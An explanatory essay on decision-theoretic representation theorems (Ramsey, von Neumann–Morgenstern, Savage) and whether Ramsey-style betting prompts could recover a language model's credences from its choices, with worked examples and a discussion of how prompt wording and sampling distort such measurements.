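# Representation theorems in decision theory and whether language models have preferences from which credences can be derived

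## Credences, preferences and what a representation theorem proves

A representation theorem in decision theory proves that sufficiently orderly preferences fit two numerical functions, one for how strongly an agent believes things and one for how much the agent values them. Frank Ramsey sketched the first in 1926. Leonard Savage published the best-known version in 1954, and Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker worked out another in the 1960s. Decision theorists use these results to explain where numbers for belief could come from, since nobody observes such numbers directly. The theorems' conditions concern only the pattern of an agent's preferences, so it makes sense to ask whether something other than a human could meet them.

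Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are an obvious candidate for applying representation theorems. Researchers often want to know a model's *credence*, its degree of belief in a proposition on a scale from 0 to 1. Asking the model is the easiest method, but models learn from a vast amount of human writing in which people often say how sure they are, so a model that answers "about 80%" may only be producing what a person would write at that point. One alternative is to set aside what the model reports and look at what it chooses. A woman who takes an umbrella gives some evidence of what she thinks about rain, whatever she says about it, and representation theorems formalize this idea.

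### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into *token probabilities*, which add up to 1. A program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, and the text grows in this way. If xₖ is the score of token k, the conversion is

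P(token k) = exp(xₖ/T) / Σᵢ exp(xᵢ/T)

where T is the *temperature*, a setting that the user controls (economists use the same formula for noisy choice, with utilities in place of scores). Suppose only two tokens are in play, with scores of 2 and 1. At T = 1 the higher-scoring token has a probability of about 73%. At T = 0.5 that rises to 88%, and at T = 2 it falls to 62%, although nothing in the model itself has changed.

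A change in the wording of the prompt, the text that a user or developer supplies, can shift every token probability. Any belief or preference that an experimenter measures is therefore one that the model displays under a particular prompt. After the initial training on text, developers also train most chat models to reply in the character of a helpful assistant. This *assistant persona* has its own habits, such as how it words doubt, and a prompt can often replace it with another character. We may therefore learn about the persona from an answer, and rather little about anything more stable underneath.

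Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe three usual ways of measuring a model's confidence, and illustrate them with the proposition that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*:

- **Stated probability.** The experimenter asks how confident the model is and takes the reply, say 75%, at face value.
- **Frequency of answers.** The experimenter asks who directed the film 100 times. If "David Fincher" comes back 95 times, the model's confidence is about 95%; if it comes back 40 times, about 40%.
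- **Token probability.** The experimenter asks whether the proposition is true or false and reads off the probability of the token "True".

Keeling and Street doubt that a model's stated probabilities, the frequencies of its sampled answers or its token probabilities reveal its credences. A stated probability is randomly sampled, so another sample might have given a different number. Frequencies avoid this problem but depend on the temperature and the sampling method. Many programs sample only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches some threshold, and a threshold near zero makes almost any model look consistent. Keeling and Street think this can be addressed by sampling with no threshold at the temperature used in training, typically 1. Even then, they argue, nobody has described a mechanism that would make the spread of answers track the model's credences. Token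 probabilities have the further problem that they apply to pieces of text, whereas credences apply to propositions.

Good accuracy would not settle the matter either. A forecaster is *calibrated* if, for example, 80% of the propositions she assigns 80% probability turn out true. Keeling and Street cite Stephanie Lin and colleagues' point that a model could achieve calibration by imitating a calibrated person.

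Keeling and Street observe that for someone who derives credences from choices, the relevant evidence would be consistent choice behaviour, not reports or frequencies of answers. Whether credences derived this way are mental states or only constructs is a separate dispute. A model's choices are also tokens, and the prompt and the temperature affect them as much as they affect reports. But choices allow a demanding test, because hundreds of them must fit together in a specific way before any credence function can account for them, whereas a single report has little else to be consistent with.

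### From one choice to a credence

*The Role of Subjective Probability and Utility in Decision-Making* (Suppes, 1956) describes a bread distributor who must place his order the evening before he sells. He can sell at most 700 loaves on a rainy day and 900 on a fair day. His profits are as follows.

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Order 700 loaves | $21.00 | $21.00 |
| Order 800 loaves | $19.00 | $24.00 |
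| Order 900 loaves | $17.00 | $26.50 |

The columns are *states*, ways the world might be. The entries are *outcomes*, what the agent gets. Each row is an *act*, which assigns an outcome to every state. A *utility* is a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome. The *expected utility* of an act is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by the agent's credence in the state that yields that outcome.

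The distributor's *preference ordering* is his ranking of the acts, and its basic relation is "A is at least as good as B". He strictly prefers A to B if A is at least as good as B but B is not at least as good as A, and he is indifferent between them if each is at least as good as the other.

Suppose his utilities equal his profits in dollars, and let p be his credence in rain. Ordering 700 loaves has an expected utility of 21, ordering 800 has 24 − 5p, and ordering 900 has 26.5 − 9.5p. So 800 loaves is the best order only when p is between about 0.56 and 0.60. If he maximizes expected utility and orders 800, we know his credence in rain to within a few hundredths.

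However, the inference depends heavily on the assumption about utility. Suppose a profit of only $17 would leave him unable to pay a bill, so that its utility for him is 5, while his other utilities stay the same. Ordering 900 loaves now has an expected utility of 26.5 − 21.5p, and 800 is the best order for any credence in rain between about 0.15 and 0.60. We cannot tell from his choice alone whether he thinks rain fairly likely or fears the low profit. A man with the original utilities and a credence of 0.58 ranks the acts in the same order (800, 700, 900) as a man with the altered utilities and a credence of 0.3. We seem to need the utilities before we can find credences from choices, and the credences before we can find utilities.

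### Existence and uniqueness

A representation theorem addresses this by considering a great many preferences at once. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, give the typical form: if an agent's preferences obey certain constraints, one can represent them as the result of maximizing expected utility with a unique probability function and a unique utility function. (They add that "unique" is slightly too strong for utility.)

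Such a theorem has two parts. The *existence* part guarantees at least one pair of functions, a credence function P and a utility function u, such that the agent finds A at least as good as B exactly when the expected utility of A is at least that of B. The *uniqueness* part specifies how much the pair can vary. Existence alone is of little use for measuring belief. In the example of the two bread distributors, two quite different credences in rain fit the same ranking of three acts, and the ranking gives no reason to pick one over the other.

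Some freedom always remains in the choice of a utility scale, as the standard comparison with temperature shows. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit means multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32. Both scales are equally good, because the zero and the size of a degree are conventions. Temperatures of 10, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius become 50, 68 and 104 degrees Fahrenheit. On either scale, the second increase is twice the first (20 against 10 in Celsius, 36 against 18 in Fahrenheit). The conversion therefore preserves comparisons of differences, but it doesn't preserve ratios of the temperatures themselves, since 20 is twice 10 but 68 is not twice 50.

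A change of this kind, from u to au + b with a greater than zero, is a *positive affine transformation*. In most of the theorems, utility is unique up to such a transformation. A theorem such as Savage's allows only one credence function for given preferences, among representations of the kind he considers.

Preferences with less structure give less informative utilities. If an agent can only rank finitely many options, and the ranking is complete and transitive, some utility function reproduces the order, but so does any other that gives higher numbers to preferred options. Expected utility makes sense only if the distances between utilities are also meaningful, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows. A 50-50 gamble between options with utilities of 2 and 4 has an expected utility of 3, while one between options with utilities of 0 and 5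 has an expected utility of 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the options in the same order but raises the second gamble's expected utility to 5, so the second gamble now looks better than the first.

### Rationality axioms and structural axioms

Suppes insisted on distinguishing two kinds of constraint in a theorem. A *rationality axiom* requires consistency. Transitivity, for example, requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. A *structural axiom* requires the ordering to cover enough options, or fine enough ones, for the proof to work. The main structural axiom in his own system requires that for any two acts there is a third whose outcome in every state is halfway in value between theirs. Unless the agent is indifferent between all acts, this axiom and some of the others together require infinitely many acts. The bread distributor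 has only three, but Suppes did not call him irrational for that. He concluded instead that the theory does not apply to the distributor's situation.

A few years later, Suppes (1960) proposed an exact test in *Some Open Problems in the Foundations of Subjective Probability*. An axiom is one of pure rationality if, whenever it holds for a set of options, it also holds for every subset of those options. Transitivity passes because removing options cannot create a violation, but the halfway axiom fails because removing the option in the middle can.

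Some structural axioms restrict the agent's utilities rather than assert that something exists. Davidson and Suppes (1956), in *A Finitistic Axiomatization of Subjective Probability and Utility*, assumed that all outcomes are equally spaced in utility so that they would need only finitely many options. Suppes thought this assumption was manageable in some laboratory experiments but unrealistic in general.

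Completeness, the axiom that the agent can compare any two options, is harder to classify. It passes the 1960 test, and Suppes counted it as an axiom of pure rationality, but many philosophers deny that a rational agent must have a view on every comparison. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists follow Jeffrey and require only that the agent could fill in the missing comparisons without violating the other axioms.

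An agent with intransitive preferences is usually considered irrational. But an agent whose preferences cover too few options may be consistent and still have no determinate credences that a representation theorem could recover.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The simplest theorem with numerical distances comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who published it in the 1940s. The options are *lotteries*, which yield outcomes with stated probabilities. The agent's preferences must satisfy four axioms:

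1. **Completeness.** For any two lotteries, at least one is at least as good as the other.
2. **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. **Continuity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then for some probability p the agent is indifferent between B and a lottery with chance p of A and chance 1 − p of C.
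4. **Independence.** A is at least as good as B exactly when a lottery with chance p of A and chance 1 − p of C is at least as good as one with chance p of B and chance 1 − p of C, for any C and any p above zero.

The set-up also includes a structural requirement that any mixture of two lotteries be among the options. The theorem also treats a lottery over lotteries as equivalent to the simple lottery with the same overall chances.

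Continuity is the main axiom that lets us measure utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who ranks three holidays, with Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We can give Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, then offer the person a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, varying the chance of Cardiff until they are indifferent. If they are indifferent when that chance is 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. If we had started with 1 for Amsterdam and 5 for Cardiff, Bangkok would have a utility of 4. The two scales differ only by a positive affine transformation.

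Independence extends the scale to every other lottery. Consider an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam. Since Bangkok is as good as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, we can substitute that lottery for Bangkok, which gives a 3/8 chance of Cardiff and a 5/8 chance of Amsterdam. The utility of the original lottery is therefore 3/8, which is its expected utility, ½ × ¾ + ½ × 0. Every lottery reduces in this way to a lottery between the best and worst outcomes, and the agent prefers whichever lottery reduces to the greater chance of the best outcome. Conversely, anyone who maximizes expected utility satisfies the four axioms.

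People often violate independence, and the best-known example comes from the economist Maurice Allais. One ticket is drawn from 100. In the first choice, the safe option pays $2,400 on every ticket, while the risky option pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the safe option. The second choice is the same except that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option, and now many people switch to the risky option. Within each choice, tickets 35 to 100 pay the same under both options, so they cancel out when the expected utilities are compared. Both choices therefore depend on whether 0.34 u($2,400) is larger than 0.01 u($0) + 0.33 u($2,500). For people who switch, it would have to be larger in the first choice and smaller in the second, so no utility function fits both.

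Even if an agent satisfies all four axioms, the theorem doesn't let us derive its credences. The probabilities, such as the 3/4 in the holiday lottery, are given in the descriptions of the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* classes such probabilities as objective chances, and Davidson and Suppes objected that von Neumann and Morgenstern had given them no behavioural interpretation. Likewise, an experimenter who writes "a 75% chance of this and a 25% chance of that" into a prompt may be able to work out a language model's utilities from its choices, but not its credences, because the prompt supplied every probability.

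Most decisions come without such numbers. A mountaineer considering a summit attempt may have weather statistics for the region, but she has to judge how well they apply to the day of the climb. Recovering her credence in good weather from her choices requires options whose outcomes depend on the weather, and a way to measure her utilities without already assuming her credences.

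## Ramsey's method of measuring belief by bets

In 1926, well before von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, Frank Ramsey, a philosopher and mathematician at Cambridge, worked out how to get both credences and utilities from choices. He described the method in "Truth and Probability", published posthumously in 1931. Ramsey held that a degree of belief has no precise meaning until we specify how to measure it, and he didn't think we could measure it by how strong a belief feels. His reason, quoted in *Ramsey’s Representation Theorem* (Bradley, 2004), was that people often have practically no feeling about their firmest beliefs, because they take them for granted. He thought that a firm belief differs from a weak one in how far a person would act on it.

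The traditional way to measure the strength of a person's belief is to offer a bet. If a woman will pay up to $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, we put her credence in rain at 0.3. Ramsey considered this method sound in principle but inexact. Some people enjoy gambling and others dislike it, and being offered a bet may change what a person thinks. An extra dollar also tends to matter less to someone who already has many. Suppose the woman has $100, her credence in rain is exactly 0.5, and her utility for money is the square root of the amount she has. She will pay at most $43.75 for the ticket, which leaves her with either $156.25 or $56.25. The square roots of these amounts are 12.5 and 7.5, which average 10, the square root of the $100 she started with. We would therefore record her credence as about 0.44 instead of 0.5.

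To correct the error we would need her utilities, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's method of finding them requires probabilities given in advance. Ramsey solved this by measuring belief and value together, from the same set of choices. He assumed that people act in the way they think most likely to get them what they want. He knew this theory was out of favour as a general psychology, but he thought it roughly right for deliberate choices, and he compared it to Newtonian mechanics, which is still useful though false.

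### From an even bet to a credence

Ramsey's own account is only a sketch. Elliott (2017), in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, reconstructs the steps. They use gambles of the form "a if p, b if not", where a and b are outcomes and p is a proposition. A proposition is *ethically neutral* for an agent if its truth makes no difference to how much she values any outcome. (The term has nothing to do with morality.)

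The experimenter begins by looking for an ethically neutral proposition that the agent believes to degree one half. Suppose she strictly prefers a to b. If she thinks p more likely than not, she will prefer "a if p, b if not" to "b if p, a if not", because the better outcome then depends on the likelier event. If she thinks p less likely than not, she will prefer the second gamble. When she is indifferent, her credence x in p must satisfy

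x u(a) + (1 − x) u(b) = x u(b) + (1 − x) u(a)

which simplifies to (2x − 1)(u(a) − u(b)) = 0. Since a and b differ in value, x is ½. All the experimenter had to know about her utilities was that they differ.

This proposition then makes it possible to compare differences in value. Both sides of a gamble on p carry the same weight, so the weights cancel. If the agent is indifferent between "a if p, d if not" and "b if p, c if not", then u(a) + u(d) = u(b) + u(c), and therefore

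u(a) − u(b) = u(c) − u(d)

Bradley describes how to build a scale from such comparisons. We assign 1 to a good outcome, 0 to a bad one, and 0.5 to an outcome that the agent finds exactly as good as an even bet between them. We then bisect each half in the same way and repeat until the scale is as fine as we need.

Finally, we can measure her credence in any other proposition q. If she is indifferent between a for certain and "b if q, c if not", where b and c differ in value, then

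P(q) = (u(a) − u(c)) / (u(b) − u(c))

Suppose Ruth ranks five prizes from best to worst: a bicycle, a radio, a coat, a lamp and a mug. She doesn't care how a particular coin lands.

1. She is indifferent between "bicycle if heads, mug if tails" and "mug if heads, bicycle if tails". Her credence in heads is 0.5.
2. We set the bicycle at 1 and the mug at 0. She finds the coat exactly as good as "bicycle if heads, mug if tails", so the coat is at 0.5.
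3. She finds the radio as good as "bicycle if heads, coat if tails" and the lamp as good as "coat if heads, mug if tails". The radio is at 0.75 and the lamp at 0.25.
4. She is indifferent between the radio for certain and "bicycle if the 8:15 train is late, mug if not". Her credence that the train will be late is (0.75 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 0.75.

The choice of scale does not affect the result. With the bicycle at 10 and the mug at 2, the radio is at 8, and (8 − 2) / (10 − 2) is still 0.75.

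The choice of prizes shouldn't affect the measured credence either. Ramsey had to assume this, but Ruth's preferences could violate it. "Coat if the train is late, mug if not" ought to be worth 0.375 to her, halfway between the lamp and the coat. If she is instead indifferent between that gamble and the lamp, the formula gives her a credence of 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5 in the same proposition.

Ruth may care whether the train is late. Ramsey noted that q need not be ethically neutral, provided that b includes the truth of q and c includes its falsity. The outcomes are then "a bicycle and a late train" and "a mug and a punctual train", each with its own place on the scale.

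The result also depends on assuming that Ruth maximizes expected utility. Elliott (2017) points out in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction* that a uniqueness result holds only relative to a decision rule, so a different rule might give a different credence for the same choices.

### What the preference ordering must contain

Ramsey listed eight axioms. Some are familiar demands of consistency, such as transitivity of indifference. Equal differences must be transitive too, and swapping one neutral half-credence proposition for another must not change a preference. The structural demands are much heavier:

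- There must be at least one ethically neutral proposition that the agent believes to degree one half. Most of the other axioms rely on it, because it defines equal differences.
- The agent must rank gambles that join outcomes to propositions very freely. The first step needs both "a if p, b if not" and "b if p, a if not", so a and b must each be compatible with p and with its negation. Ramsey had started by treating outcomes as complete courses of the world, but a complete course of the world already settles whether p is true. He had to leave some outcomes slightly unspecified.
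- There must be an outcome for every value in between. For any two outcomes, a third must lie exactly halfway, which requires infinitely many outcomes, as Suppes's halfway axiom did for acts. Each gamble also needs a sure outcome that is exactly as good.
- No outcome may be infinitely better or worse than another.

Ramsey didn't give a full proof that these axioms suffice. He thought working out the details would be like calculating "to seven places of decimals a result only valid to two". Bradley fills in much of the missing proof by connecting Ramsey's argument to Otto Hölder's theory of measurement, which gives conditions under which comparisons of differences behave like subtraction of numbers.

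Ramsey also argued that the resulting credences obey the laws of probability, using more complicated gambles to define conditional credences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey*, his definition of credence already presupposes that an agent's credences in a proposition and its negation add up to 1. Bradley objects to the proof that credences are additive, which requires that, for any value, there is one world of that value where a given proposition is true and another where it is false. He argues that this requirement is inconsistent with Ramsey's framework, and that a similar assumption about propositions rather than worlds avoids the inconsistency. In *Probability and Partial Belief*, a 1929 postscript, Ramsey gave up the psychological reading of his theory and treated subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that we maximize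 expected utility.

### Objections to ethical neutrality

The first step requires a neutral proposition. Suppose a woman gives an umbrella a utility of 8 on a wet day and 2 on a dry day, and sunglasses the reverse. The gamble "umbrella if it rains, sunglasses if not" is worth 8 to her whether or not it rains, and the swapped gamble is worth 2. She will prefer the first gamble whatever her credence in rain, so the test would never detect a credence of one half.

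It is much harder to show that any proposition is neutral. Ramsey's definition relied on logical atomism, a theory associated with Ludwig Wittgenstein on which a set of independent atomic facts fixes every possible world. An atomic proposition is neutral if the agent is always indifferent between two worlds that differ only in whether it is true. The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel objected that almost no proposition meets this definition. He didn't care whether Dan Quayle, the former US vice-president, had an even number of hairs on his head, but he would care in a world where he had bet money on it. Elliott replies that the two worlds must agree on every other atomic fact, including who gets paid, so the bet gives Sobel no reason to prefer either world. He thinks the more serious problem is that few philosophers still accept logical atomism, and without it we have no clear notion of worlds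 that differ in a single fact.

Bradley defines neutrality without using atoms. A proposition p is neutral if, for every proposition Q, the agent is indifferent between Q, Q with p, and Q with not-p. A coin landing heads fails this test when Q is the proposition that either the coin lands heads and I receive $100,000, or it doesn't and someone kicks me in the shins. I am not indifferent between Q with heads, which gets me the money, and Q with tails, which gets me kicked. Elliott argues that one can build such a Q for any proposition whose truth is an open matter, so none of them comes close to being neutral in this sense.

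We could require indifference only for the outcomes that appear in the gambles, which blocks the counterexample if those outcomes are specific enough. Elliott thinks we would still lack a good reason to believe that most agents have a neutral proposition. Neither rationality nor expected utility theory requires one. If Ramsey's procedure is supposed to define credence, an agent without a neutral proposition would seem to have no credences, which is hard to believe.

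Elliott's alternative is to swap outcomes of equal value rather than the outcomes themselves, so the test works even for the woman with the umbrella, who cares a good deal about the rain. She finds an umbrella on a wet day exactly as good as sunglasses on a dry day, and an umbrella on a dry day exactly as good as sunglasses on a wet one. We can learn this by asking her to rank those four outcomes, without knowing how likely she thinks rain is. Suppose she values each of the better two at 8 and each of the worse two at 2. Now we offer her a choice between the umbrella and the sunglasses, whatever the weather. If she is indifferent and x is her credence in rain, then 8x + 2(1 − x) = 2x + 8(1 − x), so x is ½.

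Elliott replaces the neutral proposition with an axiom that any two outcomes can each be swapped for an equally good one, with some half-credence proposition true in one replacement and false in the other. He suggests imagining two histories that differ only in how an unobserved coin landed long ago. This condition seems much easier to meet than Ramsey's, because the coin may still matter enormously in other histories. Elliott concedes that some outcomes might have no suitable equals, which would leave some comparisons of value undefined.

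Assuming that different prizes give the same credence, Elliott's theorem yields a unique credence function and a utility function unique up to a positive affine transformation, but the credences need not be probabilities. An agent could satisfy the axioms and still have more credence in a proposition than in a weaker one that it implies. Elliott welcomes this, since ordinary people are probably incoherent too. His version keeps other idealizations of Ramsey's. It requires the agent to have infinitely many preferences over outcomes too detailed for anyone to imagine, and the agent's beliefs may change while we are measuring them.

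### The procedure as prompts

Ramsey imagined convincing a subject that the experimenter had the power of the Almighty and could bring about any outcome. Jeffrey objected that a person who believed this would no longer have the beliefs we wanted to measure. Elliott reports Bradley's suggestion that we ask people to choose as if the options were available. We can ask a language model to do the same. The prizes below go to a school, because whether a bet could ever pay a model is a separate question.

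1. "Should the school receive a new library or a new noticeboard?" This checks that the prizes differ in value.
2. "Someone will toss a coin. Option A: a library if it lands heads, a noticeboard if tails. Option B: a noticeboard if heads, a library if tails. Choose A or B."
3. "Option A: a library if the coin lands heads, a noticeboard if tails. Option B: a set of microscopes either way. Choose A or B." The experimenter varies the sure gift until the model is indifferent, then repeats the question with other pairs to fill in the scale.
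4. "Option A: a library if Lima is further south than Darwin, a noticeboard if not. Option B: a set of microscopes either way. Choose A or B." The experimenter again varies the sure gift. Its place on the scale is the model's credence about Lima.

Because a program samples the answers, we might count the model as indifferent when it picks each option about half the time.

Researchers have used prompts that resemble parts of Ramsey's method. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) has a model choose between a numerical chance of winning $100 and a chance of the same prize described in words. This is close to Ramsey's last step, except that a stated chance replaces the sure gift. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) asks how much of $100 a model would pay for a gamble with stated chances. Both supply probabilities in the prompt and use money as the prize, so they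 don't separate belief from value as Ramsey wanted.

If the answers change with the wording, step 2 fails first. It requires an exact tie between two gambles that use the same prizes and coin and differ only in which prize goes with which outcome. A slight bias towards option A, or towards whichever option mentions the library first, would break the tie. The experimenter would then have no half-credence proposition, and so no scale from which to derive a credence about Lima.

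Wording can also produce a false tie. Suppose a model always picks option A, and the experimenter presents each pair in both orders to cancel out the effect of position. The model will choose each gamble half the time and appear indifferent whatever the proposition is. Step 1 will detect this problem, because the model will also appear indifferent between the library and the noticeboard. But it will miss a model that chooses by position only when the options are close.

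A false tie distorts the later measurements. Suppose the model's credence in heads is 0.6 but the experimenter takes it to be 0.5. The gift marked 0.5 on the scale then has a true value of 0.6, and the gift marked 0.75 has a true value of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84. Even if every later answer is unbiased, the experimenter will measure a credence of 0.84 about Lima as 0.75.

The experimenter could avoid the search for a tie by writing that the coin is fair, but the 0.5 would then come from the prompt, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries. Wording could also still affect step 4. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) contains a useful pattern for checking this, which words the same decision threshold as an insurance premium and payout, the stake and winnings of a bet, or the price and profit of a contract. For a threshold of 0.25, the premium, stake and price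 are all 100. If the event happens, the insurance pays out 400, while the bet and the contract bring a net gain of 300, which is 400 less the 100 paid. If the agent's utility is proportional to these amounts, it should accept whenever its credence in the event is above 0.25, whichever description it reads.

A simpler check is to reverse the order of the clauses. Elliott adds an axiom that requires indifference between "b if q, c if not" and "c if not-q, b if q". Suppose a model values a library at 1 and a noticeboard at 0. It values "a library if Lima is further south, a noticeboard if not" at 0.7, but values the same gamble at 0.6 when the noticeboard comes first. The first value implies a credence of 0.7 that Lima is further south, and the second implies a credence of 0.4 that it is not, so the two credences add up to 1.1 rather than 1.

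## Savage's theorem on preferences over acts

Ramsey's method uses an ethically neutral proposition to measure utilities, and then derives credences. The American statistician Leonard Savage derived the credences first. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) compares bets that offer the same prize on different events, so an experimenter needs to know only that the agent wants the prize. This method needs no neutral proposition, but the agent has to rank an enormous collection of options.

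### States, outcomes and acts

In one of Savage's examples, a man is finishing an omelet. His wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and he must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten.

| | Egg is good | Egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs destroyed |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
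| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, one good egg destroyed | five-egg omelet |

Savage identifies an act with its row in such a table, a function that assigns an outcome to every state. Each state must specify everything that affects the outcome apart from the choice itself. If the man isn't sure whether one rotten egg spoils an omelet, Savage would split the two states into four, one for each combination of a good or rotten egg with a yes or no answer to that question. "The egg is rotten" is then true in two of the four states. Savage calls a set of states an *event*, and his theorem assigns credences to events.

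### The seven postulates

Below, f, g, h and k are acts, x and y are outcomes, and A and B are events. "f ≽ g" means that the agent considers f at least as good as g, and "f ≻ g" means that the agent strictly prefers f to g. "(f if A, h if not)" is the act that has f's outcomes in the states in A and h's outcomes in all other states. An outcome's letter also stands for the constant act that yields that outcome in every state.

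- **P1, ordering (rationality).** Preferences between acts are complete and transitive. Either f ≽ g or g ≽ f, and if f ≽ g and g ≽ h, then f ≽ h. *Example:* if the bowl is at least as good as the saucer, and the saucer at least as good as the bin, then the bowl is at least as good as the bin.
- **P2, the sure-thing principle (rationality).** If two acts have the same outcomes outside A, it doesn't matter what those shared outcomes are. (f if A, h if not) ≽ (g if A, h if not) exactly when (f if A, k if not) ≽ (g if A, k if not). *Example:* if two holiday plans both include a museum when it rains, replacing the museum with a film in both should not change which plan is better.
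- **P3, stable tastes (rationality).** Learning that an event has happened doesn't change the ranking of outcomes. If A is an event that the agent doesn't dismiss as practically impossible, (x if A, h if not) ≽ (y if A, h if not) exactly when x ≽ y. *Example:* a woman who prefers $10 to $5 also prefers a bet that pays $10 on rain to one that pays $5 on rain.
- **P4, irrelevance of the prize (rationality).** The size of the prize doesn't affect which event the agent would rather bet on. If x ≻ y and x′ ≻ y′, then (x if A, y if not) ≽ (x if B, y if not) exactly when (x′ if A, y′ if not) ≽ (x′ if B, y′ if not). *Example:* a man who would stake a dollar prize on rain rather than snow would do the same with a penny.
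- **P5, something at stake (structural).** There are outcomes x and y with x ≻ y. *Example:* the agent would rather have a dollar than nothing.
- **P6, fine division of states (structural).** If f ≻ g and x is any outcome, finitely many events A₁, …, Aₙ divide up the states so finely that changing either act to x on any one of them leaves the preference intact. For every i, (x if Aᵢ, f if not) ≻ g and f ≻ (x if Aᵢ, g if not). *Example:* a woman who prefers $10 to $5 still does so if the $10 comes with a broken leg should one particular sequence of 40 coin tosses come up.
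- **P7, dominance by outcomes (rationality).** If f is at least as good as every outcome that g could yield, then f ≽ g. The same holds with "at most as good" throughout, and also when we consider only the states in some event A. *Example:* an owner who would rather keep a painting than receive any price an auction might bring should not put it up for auction.

By Suppes's test, P5 and P6 are structural because deleting options can make them false. P3, P4 and P7 require preferences to be consistent, but they apply only if the agent ranks constant acts.

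The name of P2 comes from Savage's example of a businessman who is considering buying a property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and he would also buy if he knew the Democrat would, so he buys. Savage thought that hardly any other principle of decision outside logic found such ready acceptance. He didn't make the businessman's reasoning a postulate because it refers to what the man would do if he knew something, and knowledge would need postulates of its own. P2 captures the same idea using only preferences between acts. It lets us say that f is at least as good as g *given A*, meaning that f would be at least as good if the two acts had the same outcomes outside A. If f is at least as good as g given A and also given not-A, we can turn f into g by replacing its outcomes with g's, first on A and then on the remaining states. Neither step is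 an improvement, so f ≽ g.

P6 has to hold even when x is a terrible outcome, so it rules out infinitely bad ones. Savage argued that people who call death infinitely bad don't value it that way if they would risk crossing a street to greet a friend.

### From bets to credences

Savage imagines a man holding a brown egg and a white egg that he is about to open. We offer him a dollar if he picks one that turns out to be good, and promise to replace both eggs with good ones whatever happens, so that he has no other stake in the matter. If he picks the brown egg, Savage says that the brown egg's being good is more probable to him than the white egg's being good. In general, if x ≻ y, event A is at least as probable as B for an agent when

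(x if A, y if not) ≽ (x if B, y if not)

P4 guarantees that every prize gives the same answer. Mayo-Wilson (2014), in *Notes on Savages Foundations of Statistics*, proves step by step that P1 to P5 give this ranking of events three properties:

1. It is complete and transitive. This follows from P1 and P4, with P5 supplying a prize worth betting for.
2. If event D overlaps neither A nor B, then A is at least as probable as B exactly when "A or D" is at least as probable as "B or D". This follows from P2.
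3. No event is less probable than an impossible one, and a certain event is more probable than an impossible one. This follows from P3 and P5.

To see how P2 produces the second property, suppose Ash, Birch and Cedar are horses in a race, and a woman would rather have $10 if Ash wins than $10 if Birch wins. Both bets pay nothing if Cedar wins. We now change both to pay $10 if Cedar wins. P2 requires her preference to stay the same, so she thinks "Ash or Cedar" more probable than "Birch or Cedar".

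A ranking of events may fit many sets of credences, or none. If all we know is that a man thinks rain more probable than no rain, any credence in rain above one half will fit. Savage notes in his second edition that Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg found, in 1959, rankings over finitely many states that have all three properties but that no probability function fits.

P6 solves both problems, because it implies that the states can be cut into as many equally probable events as we like. Suppose there are n of them. Each must have a probability of 1/n, since their probabilities are equal and add up to 1. Let k(A, n) be the largest number of these events that we can combine without getting something more probable than A. Then P(A) is at least k(A, n)/n and no more than 1/n above it. As n grows the gap closes, and

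P(A) = lim k(A, n)/n as n → ∞

No other probability function fits the ranking. Savage defended P6 by asking readers to imagine tossing a coin of their own choosing many times. The coin needn't be fair, as long as each particular sequence of tosses is so improbable that adding it to the less probable of two events still leaves that event less probable.

A fair coin makes the measurement easy. Suppose Nora is expecting a parcel and we want her credence that it will arrive on Friday. We first check that she is indifferent between $20 bets on any two of the 16 sequences of four tosses. Her credence in each sequence is therefore 1/16. Next we offer her a choice between $20 if the parcel arrives on Friday and $20 if the four tosses come out a certain way.

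| The coin bet pays if the tosses give | Sequences covered | Nora chooses | Her credence in Friday is |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads first | 8 | the parcel | above 8/16 |
| heads on the first or second toss | 12 | the coin | below 12/16 |
| heads first, or tails and then two heads | 10 | the parcel | above 10/16 |
| any of those 10, or tails, heads, tails, heads | 11 | the coin | below 11/16 |

Nora's credence lies between 0.625 and 0.6875. A fifth toss would give 32 sequences, and one more choice would halve the interval. Unlike the price she would pay for a ticket, these choices don't depend on how much she values money, because both bets have the same two outcomes.

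An experimenter who gives real prizes will have trouble collecting many comparisons. Savage describes a hot man who prefers a swim to a shower and a shower to a beer. Once he has chosen the swim, we can't find out how he ranks the other two, because he would now be choosing which to have in addition to the swim. The statistician W. Allen Wallis suggested having him rank all three, then drawing two at random and giving him whichever he ranked higher. This gives him a reason to rank all three honestly.

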